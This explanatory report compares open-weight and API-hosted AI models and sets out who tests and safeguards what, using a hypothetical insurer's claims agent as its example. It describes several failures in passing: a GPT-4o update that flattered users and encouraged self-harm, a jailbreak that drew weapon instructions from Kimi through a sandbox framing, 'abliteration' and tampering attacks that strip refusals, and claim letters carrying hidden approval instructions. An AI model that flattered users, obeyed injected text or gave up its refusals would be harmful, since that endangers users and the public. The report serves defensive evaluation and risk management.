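# Evaluating open-weight and API-hosted AI models: how organisations test them and who is responsible for what

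## Open weights, hosted models and the companies involved

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of these numbers, and together with the model's code they determine how the model responds to a prompt. Some of the companies that train models (the developers) publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model, subject to a licence. These models are called open-weight, and they include Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and Google's Gemma. Other developers keep their models' weights to themselves or share them only with chosen partners. Customers can use these closed models, such as Claude and most versions of GPT, only as a service. Their software usually connects through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers.

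A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or work. For example, a hypothetical insurer wants an AI agent to handle household claims. An agent is a model with access to tools that let it look things up and take actions as well as write. The insurer's agent will read a claim, find the policy and propose a payment. The insurer could build it on an open-weight or closed model, and either way could involve one outside company, several, or almost none.

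### What a download contains

An open-weight release is a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights. Smaller ones describe the model's architecture and how to split text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Most hosts bill by the token. The release normally includes a licence and often a "model card", in which the developer describes the model and its own tests of it. Running the model requires suitable chips and serving software, which uses the weights to turn a prompt into an answer. For the largest models, the hardware is a serious expense. According to TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*, the GLM model that the digital bank Revolut runs takes up about 380 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), plus 6 to 26 gigabytes for each user's working context.

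An open-weight download usually doesn't include the training data or the training code. It also leaves out most of what the developer adds when it sells access to the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, account checks, and staff who watch for abuse. A deployer who tries a model on the developer's website and then downloads the weights may therefore get a system that behaves differently, even if the weights are identical.

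"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though companies often use them interchangeably. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* uses "open-source" strictly, for a model that comes with its weights, source code and full training data. Few well-known models meet that standard. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, lists the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 as fully open. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that open-source software mostly comes under standard licences that lawyers know well, whereas open-weight developers increasingly write their own. Some of these licences limit commercial use or volume, and some forbid using the model's outputs to train a competitor.

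The comparison with open-source software is also misleading because nobody can read billions of weights and see what they do, as a programmer can with source code. Having the weights therefore mostly means being able to run any test, as often as one likes, and to study or change the model's internals.

### Four ways to reach a model

The insurer can choose from four main arrangements, which differ in who holds the weights, the serving software, the filters, the input and output logs, and the power to update the model.

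| Arrangement | Weights | Serving software | Filters | Logs | Power to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's API | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus any the deployer adds | Developer, plus the deployer's own records | Developer |
| Closed model, cloud company | Developer, and the cloud company where it runs a copy | Cloud company or developer, depending on the offer | Either or both, plus any the deployer adds | Cloud company, sometimes the developer, plus the deployer's own records | Developer makes new versions; cloud company decides when to offer them |
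| Open-weight model, third-party host | Host (and anyone else who downloads them) | Host | Host, if it has any, plus any the deployer adds | Host, plus the deployer's own records | Host |
| Open-weight model, deployer's servers | Deployer (and anyone else who downloads them) | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe. The insurer's software builds the prompt from the customer's message, the policy text and standing instructions.

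**When the insurer uses the developer's API**, its prompt goes from its own network to the developer's servers. The developer checks the insurer's account key and may run the prompt through an input filter. Its serving software then generates the answer one token at a time, and an output filter may check the answer before it goes back to the insurer. The developer can keep a record for as long as the contract allows. It can also replace or withdraw the model, and sometimes it has little choice. In June 2026, a US export-control directive restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Shivam reported in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Access returned on 1 July.

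When the insurer uses a model **through a cloud company**, the prompt goes first to that company, which may already rent computing to the insurer. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service. The cloud company checks identity and permissions and bills the insurer. Depending on the offer, it may run a copy of the closed model in its own data centres or pass the request to the developer. The insurer has to find out which, because this determines whose filters apply and whose logs hold the customer's bank details. Models offered under the same name through two routes can also differ in version and settings at any given time.

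**A third-party host** downloads published weights, runs them on its own machines and sells access through an API. To the insurer's software, this looks much like the developer's API. Alderson's *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* describes getting the same open model from either its developer, Z.ai, or an independent host, Fireworks. The customer changes the web address, access key and model name, and coding tools built for Claude or GPT keep working. But each address leads to a separate endpoint, a hosted service with its own hardware, numerical precision, settings and filters. Revolut had problems with both models and service when it moved some of its financial-crime agents to open models on the host Nebius. According to Nebius's own account, *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, DeepSeek R1 could not take in enough text at once, and Kimi K2 ran into unstable quotas under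 load. The text limit seems to come from the model, but the quota problem seems to come from the service, so a benchmark score for the weights would not predict it.

When a model runs **on the deployer's own servers**, the prompt can stay on the premises. AMD, which sells the chips for such set-ups, describes one in which a coding tool on a programmer's machine sends its request through an encrypted tunnel to a router, which translates the format and passes the request to a GLM model on the deployer's GPUs. For the insurer the path would be similar, with the claims software in place of the coding tool. No outsider sees the claim or can suddenly change the model, but no outsider filters the answer or fixes security holes either. Cooley lists the responsibilities that pass to the deployer, including access controls, usage monitoring, content safeguards and the handling of vulnerabilities. Much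 of this still holds if the insurer rents the GPUs but runs the serving software itself.

### Safeguards, and what a model can do as against what it tends to do

Developers train most models, open and closed, to refuse some requests. This is a model-level safeguard, stored in the weights and copied with them. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include input and output filters, limits on which tools an agent may use, and checks on who holds an account. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported their accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could do this because the requests ran through its own service.

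Someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away or cut them out, a procedure known as "abliteration". CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the broadcaster that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is fair for a malicious person with a copy of the files, but too strong for the insurer, whose customers can message the claims agent but cannot edit its weights. If the insurer doesn't change the weights, it keeps the trained refusals, however well they work. On its own servers, it lacks the second layer until it builds or buys one.

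Training a model to refuse requests mostly changes its tendencies, meaning what it does, and how often, in ordinary use. It has much less effect on the model's capabilities, meaning what it can produce when someone makes a serious effort to get it out. For example, Kimi 2.6 normally refuses dangerous requests but could still produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents, according to the security firm Mindgard. A Mindgard researcher obtained them by interfering with the model's system instructions and presenting the conversation as a sandbox, a closed environment for testing.

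The gap between capability and tendency also appears in routine cases, which will matter more to the insurer. A hypothetical model might spot a forged invoice nine times out of ten when asked whether the invoice is genuine, but hardly ever mention the forgery when asked only how much to pay. A tester can measure capability by giving the model its best chance to succeed, but measuring tendency requires counting how often the behaviour occurs across many ordinary cases.

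### Adoption and cost in late 2026

Cost has recently done much to make large companies take open-weight models seriously. Computer Weekly's *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI* reported that a significant number of the 1,607 executives polled by the consulting firm Capgemini in 2025 preferred proprietary AI. In November 2026 Capgemini published a survey of 500 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, which Marchandon covered in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Nearly six in ten planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, and 59% said that AI spending had significantly exceeded expectations or budget, by 24% on average. Half would keep using closed models for tasks hard enough to justify the price.

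Capgemini reported that open-weight tokens were 87% cheaper on average. It also reported that open-weight models carried 72% of September's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, but accounted for only 27% of spending. If traffic there means tokens, those shares imply a price about 86% lower, which is consistent with the 87% figure. Capgemini has a commercial interest in AI because it builds AI into clients' systems, though it can do that work with either kind of model.

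David Abitbol, who is responsible for AI infrastructure at Revolut, said in a talk that about 2,000 of the company's engineers now work mainly with GLM on 56 Nvidia B200 GPUs. KIberblick's *Revolut hostet seine Coding-KI jetzt selbst* (2026) reports a cost of about 30 cents per million tokens, a bill one tenth of the previous one, 60% less coding time and 70% less time from ticket to merged code. Engineers can still use Claude and competing models for the hardest problems.

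The savings are easier to believe than the productivity gains. Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex y pone a 2.000 ingenieros* reports that Revolut had earlier capped Claude Code at $300 per engineer per month, and the allowance ran out before the end of the month. With GLM, engineers got unlimited tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lifting the cap, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of changing models. The set-up also needed tuning. In June, responses took more than ten seconds at four requests per second; after tuning, they took under 1.8 seconds at twice the load on the same number of GPUs. Abitbol recommends storing numbers in a 4-bit format instead of an 8-bit one, which saves about 40% of GPU capacity. This technique, called quantization, can also change a model's behaviour.

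A smaller organisation is unlikely to match Revolut's economics. For *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the research institute imec tested a range of models and machines on 64 coding tasks. An open model small enough for a single GPU solved about a third of the tasks, while the frontier model solved 40 of the 64. The largest open-weight model matched the frontier model but needed a machine with eight B200 GPUs. The cost of owning hardware depended heavily on how many hours a day it was in use.

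Estimates of the shift to open-weight models vary with what is measured. On a gateway run by the web company Vercel, these models went from 7% of tokens in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), citing the Financial Times. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year. Fortune (2026), using spending data from the finance company Ramp, reported that only 6.1% of businesses paying for AI in July paid for a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. Gateway figures probably overstate the shift, because gateways attract customers who already switch between models. Ramp's figure can miss companies that run models on their own machines. Heavy users seem to be moving much of their routine work to open models, while most businesses still buy from Anthropic or OpenAI. The Next Web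 noted that Chinese developers are accepting thin margins to win customers, so the price gap may not last.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 reports spread that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's site. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories argue that open weights let more organisations build on advanced models, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think a ban is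 the wrong remedy, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. They also argue that outsiders who can examine a model will find flaws that a closed developer might miss or hide.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later. He said that the company had never sought a ban, and he accepted the points about access, competition (at least for some uses) and customer control. He argued that banning use by American businesses would do little to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The disagreement is over safety. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pathogen quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment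 risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. He also calls for tighter controls on chips for China and action against "industrial-scale distillation", the mass use of one model's outputs to train another.

The evidence so far does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open-weight models. The signatories' side can point to Hugging Face, whose staff used an open-weight model during a break-in after closed services blocked their forensic work. A defender can therefore need such a model, but one incident cannot show who gains more overall. Testing before release looks like a better way to find out. The Linux Foundation, a signatory, accepts in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that openness alone does not guarantee trust and that AI still needs rigorous testing. Such tests would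 show the insurer whether a model could help build a weapon, but not whether it misreads the exclusions in a household policy.

Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and hosts such as Fireworks, Together AI and Nebius. All of them can sell more computing when capable models' weights are free. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and it warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that customers might move to cheaper options, including open-weight models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called Anthropic's position defensible in principle but pointed to the commercial interest behind it. Amodei responds that a ban would have shielded American AI companies from competition and that Anthropic did not ask for one. Mandatory testing could still be a greater burden for a developer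 that gives its weights away than for one with large revenues, depending on where regulators set the threshold. OpenAI and Google, which earn their money mainly from closed models but also publish some open-weight ones, backed the letter too.

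## Deciding who tests and who safeguards what

However the debate about testing before release is resolved, the insurer will still have to find out which tests and safeguards others have already covered and which it must cover itself. It makes sense to settle this before testing begins, because each company can reasonably assume that another has done the job. A developer that publishes weights may expect deployers to add filters. A host may leave filters to the customer, while a customer used to closed models may assume the API includes them.

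The insurer is invented, and all figures about it are illustrative. It receives about 3,000 household claims a month, and a human claims handler will approve or change each payment that the agent drafts. Two software engineers will build and maintain the agent, and neither has ever trained a large model. They are comparing three options:

- **A:** a closed model through its developer's API
- **B:** an open-weight model on the insurer's own servers
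- **C:** the same open-weight model at a third-party host

Buying the closed model through a cloud company would mostly resemble A, with one more company to question.

### Who can see it, who can change it, who gets hurt

For each test or safeguard, the insurer can ask who can see whether it works, who can change it, and who bears the harm if it fails. Sometimes the same party is the answer to all three questions. For example, only the insurer can decide whether the agent may send payments or just draft them, so it has to make that decision. It can also check its own records to see what the agent did, and it loses the money if a payment is wrong.

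Responsibility for updates to a hosted model is harder to assign. In option A the developer decides when to change the model, and the insurer may be unable to see or stop the change. According to the Entrepreneur opinion piece *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, such an update can alter the structure, tone or quality of a model's output and force a business to repeat its evaluation. Suppose the agent rejects claims for slow leaks, which the policy excludes, but starts drafting payments for them after an update. If busy handlers approve 40 of these a month at an average of £500, the insurer loses £20,000 a month (again, illustrative figures). The developer knows it changed the model, but it has never seen the policy and has no reason to test for slow leaks. The insurer could catch the error by rerunning its tests, but it may not know it needs to.

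Holding the weights removes that problem but leaves the insurer responsible for updates. If researchers find a flaw in the open-weight model a month after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't update the copy on the insurer's servers. The insurer has to hear about the flaw and replace the files itself.

The harm may also fall on people outside these companies, such as a policyholder whose valid claim the agent rejects, or the public if a model helps someone build a weapon. These people can't inspect or adjust anything, so those with the most at stake are often unable to do the testing or safeguarding. That work should go to whoever can observe and change the part in question. If that is another company, the insurer should ask for evidence that the company has done it. If the insurer can't get evidence, it can still limit the damage, for instance by capping the payments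 the agent may draft. A contract may shift some of the cost of a failure to the host or developer, but it won't make a bad update easier to notice.

### The insurer's table

The table shows who would probably do each job if the insurer accepted standard terms unchanged. The division of jobs varies by developer and host, so the table is only a starting point. Bold type marks the gaps.

| Test or safeguard | A: closed model, developer's API | B: open weights, own servers | C: open weights, third-party host |
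|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Developer | Developer, if it ran any; otherwise **no one** | Developer, if it ran any; otherwise **no one** |
| Accuracy on claims | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Integrity of the model files | Developer | Insurer | Host, perhaps; **no one** confirms it to the insurer |
| Serving settings | Developer | Insurer | Host chooses them; **no one** compares them with the developer's |
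| Input and output filters | Developer for general misuse; insurer for anything specific to claims | **No one**, until the insurer adds them | **No one**, unless the host offers them or the insurer adds them |
| Tool permissions | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Logging | Developer logs requests; insurer logs the agent's actions | Insurer | Host logs requests; insurer logs the agent's actions |
| Patching | Developer for the model and serving software; insurer for the agent | Insurer for all software; **no one** for the weights | Host for serving software; insurer for the agent; **no one** for the weights |
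| Incident response | Developer for its service; insurer for claims | Insurer | Host for outages; insurer for claims; **no one** for faults in the model |
| Retirement of the model | Developer sets the date; insurer plans the move | Insurer | Host sets the date; insurer plans the move |

Option C has gaps in six of the ten rows, B in three and A in none. A has no gaps because the developer does the work, but the insurer takes most of that work on trust, so A isn't necessarily the safest choice. Work marked "insurer" in the table may also not get done. For example, nobody else will test the agent on real claim letters if the engineers don't.

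The gaps in C arise because the insurer has a contract with the host, which did not train the model, but not with the developer, which did. The developer may not even know that the insurer exists. If the agent starts misreading policy exclusions, the host can truthfully say that its servers are working, and the developer has no obligation to respond. In B the insurer also has to deal with a faulty model by itself, but it knows this from the start.

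Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can help with things such as making weapons or breaking into computer networks. They are the developer's job in every column, but developers of open-weight models often run them in ways that suit closed models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, proposes evaluation approaches that account for the particular risks of open weights. It also reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four standards. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Some of the other developers may well have run useful tests of another kind. Still, the insurer shouldn't fill in that row just because a model card has a section headed "safety".

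Open weights help most in the retirement row. As Shivam noted, users can keep running an open-weight model after its developer withdraws it. In B, the insurer chooses when to stop using the model. In C, the host can drop the model, but the insurer can look for another host or download the weights and run them itself. In A, the insurer has to switch to a different model and repeat its tests.

The insurer can close most of the gaps in C by asking the host. Cooley says that companies that host models may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls, though the customer then has another supplier to manage. Before signing, the insurer could ask the host which files it loaded, at what numerical precision it runs them, which filters are on, how much notice it gives of changes and whom to call about a fault in the model. If the host won't answer, the row stays empty, and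 the insurer should record that and the name of the person who decided to go ahead anyway.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

Scovetta's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026) announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on 16 October. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the two companies argue that open weights alone do not determine how risky a system is. Open and closed models can share many risks but differ in who supplies the controls.

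The paper sorts risks into five categories (bias, content, cybersecurity, data protection, and human-AI interaction) and divides these into 30 narrower types. The companies keep this list, the Enterprise Model Risk Management Taxonomy, on GitHub, where anyone can propose changes. NVIDIA has since released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing such risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported.

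The insurer could use the five categories to check its table for missing rows. Cybersecurity would probably include a claim letter with hidden instructions to approve the claim, data protection would include customers' bank details in a host's logs, and content would include a letter falsely accusing a claimant of fraud. The table more or less covers these. It omits claims handlers who stop reading the drafts they approve, which seems to belong under human and AI interaction, and lower offers to people who write poor English, which is a form of bias. The insurer should add both. For a longer search, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* provides a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, each labelled with the kind of organisation that would carry it out.

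Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's report on the guidance. If the host in option C compressed the model, the model could become easier to manipulate, and the insurer's accuracy test would not show this. The insurer therefore needs separate tests for accuracy and safeguards, and its table should name who is responsible for each.

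Retraining a model and distributing new weights may take longer than attackers need to find a new attack, so Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to keep several layers of controls that they can update quickly, such as filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. They also recommend watching for new variants of the model, changes to the sites that distribute it, new methods of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. In B this monitoring is plainly the insurer's job. In C the host is better placed to do it, because the host can spread the effort over many customers, but the insurer would have to ask whether it does.

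If a model has no cryptographic signature to confirm its origin, the two companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk. The insurer can also record any other empty row as an open risk.

The guidance has limits for an insurer building an agent. This first paper covers models, while tool permissions belong with the systems and applications around them, which the companies plan to cover in later papers. Both companies signed the July letter and have a commercial interest in the use of open-weight models. Neither is likely to conclude that a customer should do without the model, though this is no reason to distrust the list of risks.

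### Nine roles or two

A list of risks doesn't settle who should deal with them. The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang wrote after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, comes closer. The Partnership is a non-profit organisation that works on responsible AI, and by "value chain" it means everyone involved in bringing a model into use and maintaining it. The document describes nine roles:

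- companies that supply computing
- suppliers of training data
- model providers (the developers)
- model hubs and hosts
- adapters, who fine-tune a model or optimise it for particular hardware
- application developers
- distribution platforms, such as app stores
- users
- evaluators and suppliers of testing and management tools, who may come in at several stages

One company can have several roles. In A the developer has most of them, which Srikumar and colleagues think may simplify accountability but also limits what others can see. In B the insurer is host, application developer and user. In C the host may also be an adapter without thinking of itself as one, since the definition seems to cover a company that quantizes weights to fit its chips. The Partnership on AI gives developers the main responsibility for safety and misuse evaluations. Adapters and application developers have a secondary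 role, which means they should consider, adapt or support the work. A host that quantizes a model should therefore at least consider testing it again, and the insurer can reasonably ask whether it did.

The document also shows why a single risk may need several parties to manage it, using the example of intimate images generated of people without their consent. Developers can screen the training data, hosts can refuse models built for the purpose, application developers can add detection and reporting, and social media platforms can limit the spread of the images. The insurer could divide responsibility for hidden instructions in claim letters in a similar way. The developer would train the model to ignore them, the host or insurer would filter incoming text, and the insurer would ensure that an agent that follows them anyway can still only draft a payment.

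The Partnership calls its assignments an "initial workshop consensus", and participants marked several for further exploration, including parts of misuse monitoring and incident reporting. The insurer's option C is also weak in these areas. The Partnership observes that a host running models for customers can monitor usage much as an application developer can, so a host that says it has no means of spotting misuse has probably chosen not to monitor for it.

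Cloud companies use a simpler scheme, the shared-responsibility model, which divides security work between provider and customer. In Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, a customer with its own data centre is responsible for everything, and some duties pass to Microsoft when the customer moves to the cloud. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers. The platform layer covers the infrastructure, the training data, the weights and the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The application layer connects the model to data and tools. The usage layer covers what people do with the result, including who has access and what training they get. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

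What a customer is responsible for depends on what it buys. According to Microsoft, a customer that runs its own model on rented machines secures the model, the data and the application. One that builds on a hosted AI service secures its application and how people use it. With a finished product such as Copilot, the customer mainly looks after its data and users.

Options A and B both fit this scheme well; in B, the insurer has all three layers. C fits badly because the scheme has only two parties and puts the training data, the weights and the servers in a single layer. An independent host can secure its servers, but it had no part in training the model and usually can't see the training data. Microsoft is in the same position when it hosts other companies' models. It scans prominent ones for malware and backdoors but tells customers to decide for themselves whether to trust the developers,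 according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. An insurer considering C can keep Microsoft's three layers, which are easy to work with, but should add the developer as a third party and ask what each of the three does in every layer.

### Can a small deployer carry the responsibility?

Microsoft's rule that whoever performs a task secures it follows the common idea that responsibility should follow control. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, compares the user of an AI system to a driver, who is to blame for speeding even though someone else built the car. According to Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, told a conference in Lisbon that businesses must make sure the systems they deploy are secure, whether the model is open or closed. This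 makes practical sense because only a company that can change a safeguard can repair it, and it may not bother if it never has to answer for the safeguard's failure.

The objection is that holding the weights gives a small company very little control. The insurer's two engineers can change any of the billions of numbers in their copy, but they don't know which ones make the agent misread an exclusion. Microsoft advises organisations to start with ready-made AI products and leave building custom models to those with deep expertise. Running a published model is easier than building one, but it still takes skills that many companies lack. Cooley warns that a deployer that runs open weights itself may also get no indemnity from the developer, which could leave it to pay for claims alone if output infringes copyright or is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory.

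Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, argues that an organisation that self-hosts an open-weight model wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in" by default, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported. The comparison with driving supports Kolter's view at least as much as ISACA's, because drivers are responsible for their speed but aren't expected to crash-test the car.

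The objection is convincing for some rows of the insurer's table and weak for others. Dangerous-capability tests need specialists, and the results are the same for everyone who runs the same files in the same way, so having every deployer repeat them would be wasteful and unrealistic. The developer should run them before release, and the Partnership on AI includes a suggestion that open models should face a higher bar than closed ones, because fewer remedies remain after release. The RAND review suggests that most developers still fall short.

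But a developer can't be responsible for everything, because it can't see what people do to their copies and doesn't know that this particular agent drafts payments. Accuracy on claims, tool permissions and human approval depend on the insurer's own policies and systems, and two engineers and a few experienced claims handlers can deal with them. Capping drafted payments at, say, £1,000 might take an afternoon and would limit the cost of model faults that the engineers could never diagnose.

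The hardest rows for a small deployer are the ones in B that need steady, skilled work, such as maintaining filters and patching the serving software. The insurer can pay someone else to do this work or choose a different option. If it can't name the person who would install an urgent security fix on a Saturday, it should probably choose A, or C with a host that answers its questions in writing. Having only two engineers is a good reason to buy a managed service or build a less ambitious agent, but not to leave a row empty, because a wrongly rejected claim harms a policyholder just as much when the insurer is small.

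## Reading the developer's and outside evaluators' evidence

Before the insurer's engineers run any tests, they can read what others have published about each model. The main document is usually the model card or a system card, which is longer and also describes the safeguards around the model. Outside evaluators also publish reports, and several companies rank models. Some of this evidence will apply to the insurer's agent, but much of it concerns a model in a different state from the one the insurer would use.

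### What to look for in a system card

One model name can refer to the files on a download site, a hosted service with filters, or an internal version the developer never sold. Developers often test a version without trained refusals to learn what the model can do, and then the finished version to learn what it will do for customers. Both sets of results may appear in the same model card. The insurer should note the exact version next to each result, and whether filters were on.

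Suppose a developer accurately reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests in a test with an input filter on, but without the filter the model refuses only 85%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 20 would get an answer through the developer's API and 150 would get one from the insurer's own server, so the 98% figure doesn't describe option B. When testing for dangerous capabilities, however, the evaluator should switch the filters off, because they would hide what the model can do.

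Readers can easily overlook how much effort went into a test. If a model can complete a certain attack one time in ten, a tester who tries once has a 90% chance of missing it. With five independent tries the chance is 59%, and with ten it is still 35%. A statement that a model "could not" do something therefore means little without the number of attempts, the tokens allowed for each and the tools the model had. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and a model card that doesn't describe it probably understates what the model can do.

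Who did the testing also matters. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica noted. Developers know their models best and can test versions nobody else has, but they also want to sell those models. Outside evaluators can have ties to developers. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is also releasing 12 safety benchmarks it developed with Nvidia. An Nvidia model did worst in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, which is some reassurance.

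Missing results are the hardest to notice. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* points out that developers commonly omit tests of versions they have specially trained to show how far a dangerous ability can go. According to the article, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. The insurer can list the tests it expects to see and mark the ones it can't find. It shouldn't count a missing result as a pass, because the developer may not have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result.

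### Why open weights need a different test before release

A developer that finds a fault in a hosted model can fix or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Users of open weights can also remove the safeguards.

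It makes sense to test a closed model and its safeguards together, since customers get both. However, some developers let customers train a closed model further, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers used such a service to undo a closed model's protections. The developer can still monitor that service or shut it down.

For an open-weight model, it is more useful to know what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards and trained it to cause harm. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that testers need full access to the model to find this out, because they have to modify it as an attacker would, not just send prompts and read the replies.

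Paskov and colleagues use the term "proportional evaluation" for testing designed for the risks of open weights. Only one of the 37 model families in their RAND review met all four standards. The review ended in April 2026, so it doesn't cover GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. For those, the insurer has to look in the models' cards and outside reports for signs that someone made a serious effort to modify the model, tested the modified version, and let outsiders check the work.

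### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b by acting as an attacker might. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. In biology, the model practised on tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. In cybersecurity, it worked as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers then compared the modified model with other open and closed models.

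OpenAI compared the results with "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. It concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, even though the company had used its own advanced training tools. It also judged that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the evaluations at least one existing open model, without any special training, came close to the modified version.

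The research organisation METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Seven were about drawing more capability out of the model, and six were for more evaluations and benchmarks. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. METR thought ProtocolQA might determine whether a model reached the High threshold, because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, was already close to it and had beaten expert baselines on the other three biology evaluations. OpenAI ran further experiments in response. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole, or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

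This is much better evidence than a refusal rate. OpenAI tested what an attacker would want to know, put real effort into it and changed its experiments after outside criticism. The comparison with existing open models is a less convincing reason for release. If each developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the last open one, a series of small steps could eventually reach any level of danger. A fixed threshold such as High avoids this problem, as long as the company doesn't move it. The results also apply only to gpt-oss, which is now more than a year old, so they aren't evidence that a newer model from another developer is safe.

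### TamperBench

The gpt-oss study measured how dangerous one model became after tampering. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the refusals of 21 open-weight models survived nine kinds of tampering. Some of these imitated a well-meaning company that trains a model on harmless data, while others imitated an attacker.

The researchers ran 40 trials with different settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result from the trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, a model that agreed to every request would have looked dangerous even if it could no longer help. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

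Under the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had built to withstand tampering. This fits earlier findings that Hossain and colleagues cite. Researchers who design such defences often report that the defences hold for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best last only several hundred when other teams attack them. So the insurer should give little weight to a developer's statement that its model is "tamper-resistant" unless someone else has tried to break it.

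The 21 models are small, with at most about 8 billion weights each, although TamperBench also tested some with 32 and 70 billion. The score measures how readily a model answers, and a small model may readily give useless advice about weapons. TamperBench therefore can't show that any of these models is dangerous. It does suggest that a developer of open weights should assume a determined attacker will get past the model's refusals. The risk then comes from what the model can do, which depends partly on whether the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

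An insurer may want to train a model on old claims so that it learns the company's style. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, so the developer's refusal test results would no longer apply to the insurer's model, and the insurer's engineers would have to run new tests.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

A developer can also release a model in stages, which gives it time to change its plans while it still controls the weights. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time.

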